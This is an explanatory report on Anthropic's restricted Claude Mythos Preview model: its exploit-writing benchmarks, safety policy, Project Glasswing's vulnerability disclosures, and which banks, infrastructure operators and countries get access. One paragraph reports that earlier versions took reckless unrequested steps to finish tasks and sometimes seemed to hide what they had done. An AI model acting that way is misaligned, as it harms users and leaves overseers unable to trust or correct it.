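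Blocking requests for exploits would also have hurt defenders. The FreeBSD flaw had looked harmless from the source code because the system has a defence that normally stops such attacks. Anthropic only learned that the defence did not apply when the model wrote a working exploit. A maintainer with hundreds of reports may need the same kind of evidence to decide what to fix first. A classifier can't easily tell a maintainer's request from a criminal's because the two may be identical. Restricted access avoids this problem because Anthropic vets the users and so doesn't need to block their requests.

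Carlini and colleagues said that Anthropic needed to make progress on safeguards that detect and block the model's most dangerous output before people could widely use models like Mythos Preview. Anthropic planned to try new safeguards on a forthcoming, less dangerous Opus model. Starting with the less dangerous model was sensible, since a classifier mistake on Mythos Preview could have let out exploits that nobody could take back. The drawback was that customers who wanted Mythos Preview for ordinary programming or research could not use it either.

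The restriction addressed misuse and did little about what the model might do on its own. During testing, earlier versions had occasionally taken reckless steps to finish a difficult task, and in rare cases seemed to hide what they had done. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-behaved model so far, but also the one that probably posed the greatest risk of harmful actions nobody had asked for. It reasoned that a more capable model can do more damage when it goes wrong, and that people give it harder work with less supervision. The company still used the model widely in its own work.

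### What Anthropic's safety policy required

Anthropic's decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", according to a footnote in the system card. Anthropic had rewritten the policy, which sets out its voluntary approach to managing catastrophic risks, only weeks before.

The first version of the policy, from 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one needed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this system on 24 February, the day staff began using Mythos Preview. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful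 developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

A slightly revised version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), was in force when the company announced Mythos Preview. It has four capability thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons;
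- helping expert teams to make new ones that could cause far more damage than COVID-19;
- having the opportunity to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely;
- automating or dramatically speeding up research, above all research on AI.

None of the four covers cyberattacks by a model's users. Because Mythos Preview was significantly more capable than earlier models, the policy required Anthropic to discuss publicly how the model changed the company's last risk assessment. Anthropic did so in the system card and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It judged that the risk from new biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. By Anthropic's own assessment, the policy would not have stopped a general release.

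Anthropic used its own judgement in restricting the model. The April revision of its policy, which took effect five days before the announcement, makes clear that the company may hold back a model in situations the policy does not list. Anthropic called the revision's changes mostly clarifications.

Zvi Mowshowitz had criticised the missing threshold before the announcement. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he noted that the policy no longer listed cyber operations as a danger, although OpenAI and Google still tested for them, and suggested that Anthropic's models might already have exceeded any such limit. He also objected that the policy no longer required a model to pass anything before release, so outsiders had to trust the company.

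Anthropic was more cautious than its own rules required. But because those rules did not lead to the restriction, they don't specify when it should end. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives outsiders a clearer basis for judging such a decision. The capabilities Anthropic reported come close to the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and a developer that places a model above such a threshold has to explain which safeguards would justify releasing it. Anthropic said it needed better safeguards for Mythos Preview, but its scaling policy contained no standard for deciding when they were good enough.

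### The dispute over the model's abilities

Some people suspected that the claims of danger were partly advertising. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New Model Is So Scarily Powerful It Won’t Be Released* called an earlier leak about the model a de facto advertisement and noted that three of Anthropic's founders had been at OpenAI when that company declared GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Two months later, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the programme an excellent publicity move and said it was simply untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He was also suspicious of the data from Glasswing, where partners had found many flaws but patched very few, and objected that Anthropic released no details and expected people to trust it.

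Most of Anthropic's findings were impossible to check in April, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and publishing the details would have helped attackers find them. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. Outsiders could examine only a few cases, such as the flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD. An independent security company had already exploited the FreeBSD flaw using Opus 4.6, which confirms that the flaw was real. But it also makes the new model's achievement look smaller, since an older, publicly available model had managed the same attack with some human guidance.

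Anthropic offered cryptographic commitments as a partial solution. It published hashes of 15 unpublished reports and exploits. A hash is a short string of characters that a mathematical function calculates from a document. Nobody can work out the document from its hash, and it is practically impossible to produce a different document with the same hash. Once Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can calculate its hash and confirm that the company already had that exact document in April. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of telling the software's maintainers about the flaw.

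Until then, a hash proves very little. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files could be empty. The commitments do make it risky to invent findings, because Anthropic would be exposed if it later published nothing or something trivial. But they can't show that the thousands of other findings are real, or that another model would have missed them.

Two academic benchmarks that appeared after the announcement are better evidence, because other researchers designed them and they use flaws that anyone can look up. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built ExploitBench from 41 patched flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. A model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch, and has to write an exploit, which a program scores. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, roughly equivalent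 to taking over a browser tab, on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did this with the same tools, although one did it twice with its own specialised software.

ExploitGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley and other institutions, gives a model two hours to exploit each of 898 patched flaws in V8, Linux and other open-source software. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks, and Opus 4.6 did so in 15. If attacks through other flaws also count, the totals are 226 and 36.

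Cheng and colleagues report these results. Anthropic ran the trials of its own models on both benchmarks and gave the full ExploitBench records to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. The main ExploitGym results come from tests with some security defences switched off. A second model also frequently exploited flaws in the Linux kernel.

The results may also reflect memorisation, because all these flaws were public. In a few of Anthropic's own Linux tests, the model referred to published attack instructions. But recall of published attacks can't explain one ExploitBench solution Lee found, which used a method he had discussed only in private and that he and a colleague had dismissed as too complicated.

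These results do not refute Schneier, however, because he was talking about finding vulnerabilities, and the benchmarks test what a model can do with a flaw it has been given. The table separates the two abilities and includes CyberGym, in which a model has to reproduce a known flaw from a general description.

| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce a known flaw | 83% of 1,507 tasks | 67% |
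| Open-source entry points | Cause a low-tier crash | 595 crashes | About 250 to 275 |
| Open-source entry points | Take full control | 10 programs | None |
| Firefox 147 | Write an exploit | 181 successes | 2 in several hundred attempts |
| ExploitGym | Write an exploit | 157 of 898 tasks | 15 |
| ExploitBench | Write an exploit with full control | 21 of 41 flaws | None |

Mythos Preview scored about 1.2 to 2.4 times as high as Opus 4.6 in the first two rows, which cover the tests closest to finding flaws, and at least ten times as high in the exploit-writing tests. Schneier's flat denial is hard to reconcile with the first two rows, and a reader of his blog pointed out that he lacked the data to make it. But those rows compare Mythos Preview only with an older Anthropic model, and Anthropic ran the tests. Schneier also has some support from the UK institute, which found that several companies'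 models performed similarly on easier, isolated tasks.

Schneier and Anthropic disagree less than it seems. Carlini and colleagues themselves described publicly available models, including other companies', as extremely competent at finding vulnerabilities. They advised software projects without access to Mythos Preview to start using those models at once, and expected that many projects could find hundreds of flaws that way. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because it could write exploits, and Schneier's claim does not undermine that reason even if it is correct.

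## Project Glasswing: what defenders did with restricted access

Project Glasswing gave the maintainers of important software a head start with Claude Mythos Preview, but finding flaws was much quicker than fixing them. By November 2026, Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported to open-source projects. Companies that searched their own code moved faster. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

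### Terms of the programme

Anthropic began the programme on 7 April 2026 with eleven partners. They were the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft; the chipmakers Broadcom and Nvidia; the security and networking companies Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. In the launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it had also given access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It added about 150 more in June.

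Participants could use the model only for defence. They could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and secure the laptops and other devices on their networks. They could also run penetration tests, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. An even split among about 50 organisations would give each $2 million, enough for roughly a hundred searches like the one that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It promised a public report within 90 days and published it after 45.

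When Anthropic finds a flaw in someone else's software, it tells the maintainer privately and, under the policy in force in 2026, normally waits 90 days before publishing the details. If the maintainer finishes a patch sooner, Anthropic publishes about 45 days after the patch, to give users time to install it. A patch that arrives on the last day can therefore delay publication to about day 135, which is also the limit Anthropic set for the hashed documents described earlier.

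Partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. They had asked for this rule, Quartz (2026) reported, because they feared exposing sensitive findings and attracting attackers. Lawmakers and others objected that smaller organisations would lose out. Financial regulators had also privately pressed for wider sharing, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. In May, Anthropic let partners share findings with open-source maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible disclosure practices. The change mattered because companies outside the programme often use the same open-source components as the partners.

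### Open-source flaws in May 2026

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and published the results on 22 May in a progress report titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The table shows how the main figures relate.

| What Anthropic counted | Number | Relation to the other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws the model suspected, at any severity | 23,019 | The starting total |
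| Flaws the model rated high or critical | 6,202 | Part of the 23,019 |
| High or critical ratings that people had checked | 1,752 | Part of the 6,202 |
| Checked flaws that were real | 1,587 | Part of the 1,752 |
| Real flaws that reviewers also rated high or critical | 1,094 | Part of the 1,587 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | Not a subset of the 1,094, because it includes unchecked reports |
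| Reported high or critical flaws with a patch | 75 | Part of the 530 |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking. Of the 1,752 flaws they and Anthropic examined, 165 were false alarms and 493 were real but less serious than the model's rating. The remaining 1,094, or 62.4%, were confirmed as serious. Anthropic applied that percentage to all 6,202 flaws and estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 serious ones. The estimate is right only if the unchecked flaws resemble the checked ones.

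Anthropic had people check some of the 530 serious reports before sending them, but sent others unchecked because some maintainers had asked for findings immediately. It had sent 1,129 unchecked findings in total, of which the model rated 175 high or critical. If the 530 include all 175, people had checked about 355 of the serious reports, or two-thirds. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws of similar severity.

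Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530, or 14%. Nobody had yet told them about most of the 6,202 suspected flaws, so it would be unfair to measure the 75 patches against that total, which would give a rate of only 1.2%.

Anthropic's online dashboard showed larger totals on the same day because it covered flaws of every severity. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 patches. Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer, posted these figures to a security mailing list under the title *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* and noted that "disclosed" on the dashboard meant reported to maintainers, not published. About 71% of the reports had gone out without an independent check.

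These figures partly explain the low number of patches, which had made Schneier suspicious. Most of the flaws still had to be checked or reported. The patch count also covers only Anthropic's scans of open-source projects, so it leaves out flaws that the partners fixed in their own products. Anthropic did not publish a total for those.

### The count by November 2026

Patching sped up over the next five months, but so did reporting. The table covers flaws of every severity. The September column combines Anthropic's dashboard with a count by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use. His count is based on Anthropic's ledger, a public list with an entry for each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report.

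| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 in the ledger | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 on the dashboard, 202 in the ledger | 629 |

The November figures, from Anthropic's dashboard (2026), also include flaws found by other Claude models. Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws, twice the share in May. They had replied to 3,635 reports, so most knew about the flaws even if they had not fixed them.

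Checking and reporting remained slow. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 suspected flaws and confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers by this route. Anthropic attributed the remaining delay to limited capacity. It had sent another 3,225 reports directly to maintainers, without independent review. Anthropic's 94.2% confirmation rate overstates the share of useful discoveries because, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), the figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix.

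In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that the ledger listed less than half as many fixes as the dashboard, and that he could not reconcile the two. Anthropic had also withdrawn 245 entries, more than the 202 it marked as fixed, which made him doubt its claim that over 90% of the reviewed findings were real. The withdrawals are weak evidence against that claim, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and gives the finding a new hash.

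His comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. In May, the security firms had confirmed 62.4% of the model's serious ratings, so maintainers, who know the software best, seem to be stricter than the firms. Anthropic's estimate of nearly 3,900 serious flaws may therefore be too high. Garrity also cites Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used file-transfer tool. Of five findings in curl, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

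### Companies that fixed their own code

Mozilla used an early version of Mythos Preview on Firefox and, as it announced in *The zero-days are numbered*, shipped fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in version 150. It rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

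Earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to only 22 fixes, in version 148. Anthropic presents the difference as evidence of the new model's ability, but Mozilla had also changed its methods. Its engineers explain in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that they started with flaws Anthropic sent them, then built their own system. It ran many copies of a model on different files, and each copy had to write a test that triggered each suspected bug. This weeded out reports that only looked convincing. The system also removed duplicates and passed the rest to engineers to fix. Mozilla built and tested the system with Opus 4.6, so it could switch to Mythos Preview as soon as it had access.

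Mozilla generally rates a bug's severity by the kind of crash it causes, assuming that an attacker with enough time could exploit it, rather than by writing an exploit. Much of this work therefore did not depend on the model's ability to write exploits, which had led Anthropic to withhold it. An attacker usually needs to combine several bugs to take over Firefox, so a high rating does not mean that one bug would be enough. According to Mozilla's logs, the model repeatedly tried one method of escaping the browser's protective barrier and failed because of an earlier design change.

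By 22 May, Glasswing partners had together reported finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. The internet services company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and told Anthropic that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Palo Alto Networks included over five times as many patches as usual in a release. These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders cannot check most of them.

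Customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and suggests fixes, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. That is more than three times as many as Anthropic had counted in open-source projects by November, although the flaws in the two totals may differ in severity. Anthropic attributed the difference to customers repairing their own code, while open-source projects often depend on volunteers who have to read a stranger's report, check it and find time to write a patch.

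Many of those volunteers were already dealing with large numbers of worthless AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, but that average probably includes only flaws that have already been patched.

More access to the model alone would not have solved this problem, because a maintainer still had to review each change. Anthropic offered $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, which participants could also spend on checking reports and drafting patches, and donated $4 million to organisations that support open-source projects. It later arranged for the Open Source Security Foundation to help maintainers process reports. By August, projects could apply for help from a fund called 0xDAF, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen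 Cyber Defense*.

### Whether the backlog exposed users

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most of its reports were still within the 90-day window, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and Mythos Preview was adding work to an overloaded system. If the 90-day window were the main reason, most of the early reports should have led to patches by autumn.

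That does not seem to have happened. By 2 November, every report in the May total was at least 164 days old. Even if all 629 known patches had been for those 1,596 reports, 967 (61%) would still have had no known patch. Some were probably duplicates or false alarms, and Anthropic may have missed some patches, but that would have to account for nearly a thousand reports to remove the backlog. The window explains why the May figure was so low, but by November the shortage of people to check and fix flaws was a better explanation for the lack of patches.

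A flaw that a model finds was already in users' software, so a slow patch does not automatically put them in more danger than before. The danger grows if an attacker finds the same flaw before users have installed a patch. Others do find the same flaws independently. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and VulnCheck had earlier described an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE found and helped fix well before Anthropic's report. Attackers with similar models could make the same discoveries. According to CyberScoop, three security organisations, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, warned in a joint report that attackers using AI were likely to overwhelm defenders in the near term.

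Data on actual attacks from the first half of 2026 show no such wave. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity examined 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI and found evidence that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all vulnerabilities. Of 126 published flaws that he traced to Anthropic's findings, attackers had used one, a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost. Attackers used about 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication, roughly as many as in the same period of 2024 or 2025, even though the number of published vulnerabilities had grown sharply. Recorded Future (2026), another security company, found that most AI-assisted attacks in this period improved existing methods and did not run on their own.

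Two of Garrity's other figures are harder to interpret. The median time between the publication of a vulnerability and the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, which gives users less time to install patches. But the share of attacks that began on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. Neither figure shows whether AI caused the change. Evidence of an attack can take months or years to appear, and Garrity could count only vulnerabilities with a public identification number. Most of the flaws waiting in Anthropic's queue had none, so an attack using one of them might not have appeared in his data.

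Anthropic may also have reduced the danger by leaving some findings unpublished after its own deadlines. In July, Garrity identified more than 150 that had passed their disclosure dates without being published. Keeping quiet about an unpatched flaw makes it harder for attackers to find, but it also leaves users unaware of it and reduces the pressure on the maintainer to fix it.

Anthropic plans to shorten the deadlines for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a target of 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others, with possible extensions for maintainers who are making progress. Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers are getting faster, but the May reports suggest that many projects will miss them. Anthropic has promised not to send more reports than maintainers can handle, but this will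 not help with flaws it has not yet reported.

### From selected partners to verified users

Arab News reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) that a small unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement and used it regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Restricted access therefore does not guarantee that only approved organisations can use a model, and defenders may have a shorter head start than the developer intended.

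Anthropic has since given many more people access through its Cyber Verification Program, which began in spring 2026. The programme lets security professionals use Claude models with fewer of the safeguards that block cyber misuse. On 6 October Anthropic divided it into three tiers and included later Mythos models in all of them.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target time for a decision |
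|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

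The checks become stricter with each tier. An individual applying for Defense Access needs government-issued photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. A company applying for Red Team Access must provide evidence of its security work and confirm that it carries out background checks. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. All tiers prohibit extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data. Most participants must also let Anthropic keep their requests and the model's answers so that Anthropic can look for misuse.

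These terms, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), rely partly on trust. Organisations vouch for their own required security controls, and a two-day identity check can confirm that an applicant is a real person but not what that person intends to do. Anthropic therefore has to rely more on the remaining classifiers and on monitoring than it did when it chose about 50 organisations itself.

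The wider programme also makes the capability cheaper for defenders, though access still requires verification. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written for a newer model of the same class, about a third of the original Glasswing price.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access gives AI companies influence over which defenders can compete. Anthropic's new tiers partly support this. Existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access, while Anthropic tells new applicants that running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. A security firm also needs separate approval to use the models on its customers' behalf, and cannot yet sell a product that lets customers instruct the model directly. A small hospital with no security staff may therefore depend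 on finding a firm that Anthropic has approved.

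## Banks, infrastructure and other countries: who gets access

Several of the largest US banks had access to Claude Mythos Preview within days of its announcement in April 2026. Three months later, eurozone banks still had no access, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026), although their regulators were telling them to prepare for attacks by similar models.

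### What regulators told the banks

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the model, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the biggest US banks to an urgent meeting in Washington. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs among those summoned. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the White House's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television and said it was meant to make sure the bankers knew about the cyber risks.

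Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials had "figured everything out". His account suggests a joint decision, while Anthropic presented the restriction as its own. The company had discussed the model with officials before the announcement, so both accounts may be partly true.

In Britain, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In May the Bank, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates financial firms, warned in a joint statement that current models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, at lower cost. They wanted boards to understand the risk well enough to direct spending, and firms to fix more flaws faster, keep track of software from outside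 suppliers, and prepare to recover from an attack. The statement only brought together existing expectations.

In a letter dated 7 July, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), the European Central Bank (ECB) gave banks until 31 October to submit an action plan. The letter went to the 110 banks the ECB supervises directly, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, told them to start with systems that outsiders can reach over the internet, and to replace old technology that its makers no longer support. She also suggested rehearsing attacks that use zero-days or come through a supplier. The ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on computer risks by five months to free up staff for this work.

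The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, used the strongest language. Its *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) states that the new models could carry out fully automated attacks on complex systems and that no fully effective protection existed if many institutions were hit at once. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) is more cautious, and the published tests support its wording better than the ESRB's. It repeats the UK AI Security Institute's caveat that success on undefended test networks does not prove that a model could break into well-defended ones.

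### Which banks had the model

US officials encouraged banks to use Mythos Preview to look for their own weaknesses, according to Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). Anthropic publicly named only one bank with access, but Gulf Times' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* reported that others had it too.

| Banks | Access to Mythos Preview | Basis for this |
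|---|---|---|
| JPMorganChase | From 7 April | Anthropic named it as a partner |
| Bank of America | From the start of Project Glasswing | An unnamed source |
| Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs | By April | Their chief executives confirmed it |
| Citigroup | Testing it by mid-April | Unnamed sources |
| Eurozone banks | None as of July | An ECB official in May and press reports in July |

European banks had expected to get Mythos much sooner. In late April, one source told Reuters that they might have access within days, and another said days or weeks (Cyprus Mail, *Anthropic to offer Mythos AI access to European banks soon*, 2026). The same plan covered British banks. *More financial services firms to get access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Figueiredo and Gerace, 2026) reported on 3 June that more financial firms would get access. In July a Bank of England official told Parliament that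 firms were testing "those types of capabilities" on their own systems, without naming the models.

By May, large US banks were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses the model had found, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, said that month that lack of access was no excuse for inaction and made it even more important for eurozone banks to act. CPO Magazine's *ECB Warning to Euro Banks* reported that another senior ECB official, Luis de Guindos, judged those banks broadly unprepared.

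A bank without access still gets some of the benefit. If a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in Linux and the maintainers fix it, a bank in Milan can install the same patch as one in New York. But nobody else will search the software the Milan bank wrote for itself, or check how its systems fit together. Buch suggested that banks consider AI tools for scanning, and the Milan bank can use publicly available models for this work, but those models were less able to show which flaws an attacker could exploit.

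### How one flaw can reach many banks

Even a well-defended bank depends on software that other banks also use. Suppose forty banks buy the same program for sending payment files. An attacker who finds a flaw in the program can write one exploit and use it against all forty, perhaps on the same night. Some of the banks that escape may switch the program off as a precaution, which stops their payments too. The supplier then has forty customers asking for help at once, and each has to test the patch before installing it.

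The Bank of England considered three ways the danger might develop. In the best case, defenders stay ahead of attackers but have to install patches continuously, some of which cause outages. In the middle case, large banks defend themselves well, but disruption still spreads through shared suppliers or the energy and telecoms companies that banks rely on. In the worst case, attackers obtain powerful models quickly, known flaws pile up faster than anyone can fix them, and attacks on several institutions interrupt payments and trading. People may then lose confidence in the financial system before anyone knows how serious the damage is.

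Patching would still be risky with wider access, and could become riskier. A bank that finds more flaws has more changes to make, and a badly tested change can take a payment system offline without any attack. According to the ESRB, an overloaded bank has to choose between leaving serious flaws open for longer and testing patches less, which risks an outage. Banks may also come to depend on the same few AI companies to find and fix their flaws, which the ESRB and the Bank count as a new risk.

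Regulators therefore also have to deal with the suppliers. In April, Members of Parliament criticised the UK Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies under financial regulators' supervision before the end of 2026. By mid-July the government had nominated four technology suppliers. Bailey's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026) raises two further possibilities for the most important banking systems. Banks might have to show they can rebuild a system from scratch in an isolated environment, or keep a stand-in ready to provide a minimum service. Either would help against an unforeseen attack, whichever model the attacker used.

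### Power, water and hospitals

Industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, valves and turbines, are harder to patch than most bank software. Many stay in service for decades, and the manufacturer may no longer issue patches. Where a patch exists, engineers may have to stop the machinery to install it, so they wait for planned maintenance. They also need to test it carefully, because a fault could damage equipment or injure someone. If they can't patch a controller, they have to protect it in other ways, such as cutting it off from the office network. A head start of a few months is therefore less useful to a waterworks than to a company like Mozilla, which can send a new version of its browser to users within days.

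The UK institute's seven-step Cooling Tower range gives some idea of what models can do against such systems. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed at the same stage as the first version of Mythos Preview, before reaching the industrial controls, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The newer Mythos Preview succeeded three times in May, which showed that a model could also get through the industrial part of an attack, at least on one undefended range. Real plants vary widely, and success on this range is weak evidence of how a model would cope with unfamiliar equipment or with staff who notice the attack.

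Nozomi Networks' *AI Just Changed Vulnerability Discovery Forever* complains that specialists in industrial systems were largely missing from Glasswing's first partners. Nozomi sells security products for these systems, so it has an interest in making this complaint, but the launch list supports it: the partners were technology companies, security firms and one bank.

Anthropic partly corrected this on 2 June, when it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware among the industries added. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most of these organisations, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

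Choosing partners by the number of people at risk favours suppliers over their customers. The company that writes a district hospital's patient-records software might serve 100 million people, far more than the hospital does. This is a sensible way to allocate a few places, because one supplier's patch can protect every hospital that installs it. But this approach doesn't help with mistakes in a hospital's own network, or with a scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business.

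Small banks are in a similar position. The Bank of England noted that they often have simpler systems because they buy more of their software, but also have fewer security staff and less money to install patches quickly. The ESRB added that much of the cost of defence is fixed, which burdens small institutions more, and that the weakest institution can endanger the rest. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Including the June expansion, it had selected about 200 organisations, roughly one for every thousand that might need them.

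### Countries that depend on US decisions

A US decision can also take away access that foreign governments already have. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that the most capable models are becoming part of national cyber defence, that the United States can cut allies off within days, and that most countries cannot build a replacement. Their main example is the June order barring foreign nationals from two newer Anthropic models, after which the company switched the models off worldwide.

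Third, the cost of training a leading model rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run such models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with their neighbours, and ensure they can at least run models on their own soil. They also recommend keeping open-weight models as a fallback that no foreign government can switch off.

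That fallback is weaker than the models it would replace. In a joint British and American assessment in July, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in the 32-step corporate network attack, while the leading US models reached step 28.5. It did not gain full control through any of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, whereas the best US models averaged about 20. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less help from them than these figures suggest. Countries that want to avoid depending on Washington would also be relying on Chinese developers, who now lead in open-weight models.

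Woodward and Rogoyski, who published their paper as a draft without peer review, are cautious about how urgent the danger is. Most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which a government can tackle without an advanced model. Their case for negotiated guarantees is still strong, because a guarantee costs far less than training a national model, and the June withdrawal showed that a country can lose access for reasons unrelated to its own actions.

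Britain's testers faced the same dependence in September. Citing the news site Politico, Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House had asked the two companies not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until US authorities had tested them. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. The institute had usually tested models before their release, and this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted one.

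The reports rely mainly on unnamed sources, and neither company had responded to Kelly's questions when his article appeared. The request was for a delay, not necessarily a permanent refusal. A senior US official described it as normal policy for every new frontier model from an American company. But even a short delay matters if the public gets a model before the institute does. The Bank of England based much of its July assessment on the institute's results, and Bailey called its work world-leading in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Without early tests, British regulators would have to rely on the developers' claims or on whatever the US government chose to share.

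### Wider or narrower access

People who want wider access argue that it would protect more organisations, and more fairly. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have Mythos to prevent misuse and to keep any of them from having an advantage, Azhar, Dastin and Rosemain reported. The ESRB called for timely access for the whole EU and warned that offering models only to certain countries or types of institution would split the single market in finance. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* goes further, favouring giving the tools to as many defenders as possible even if some attackers get them too. It compares this with open-source software and rewards for reporting flaws, which both make software safer while also exposing its weaknesses.

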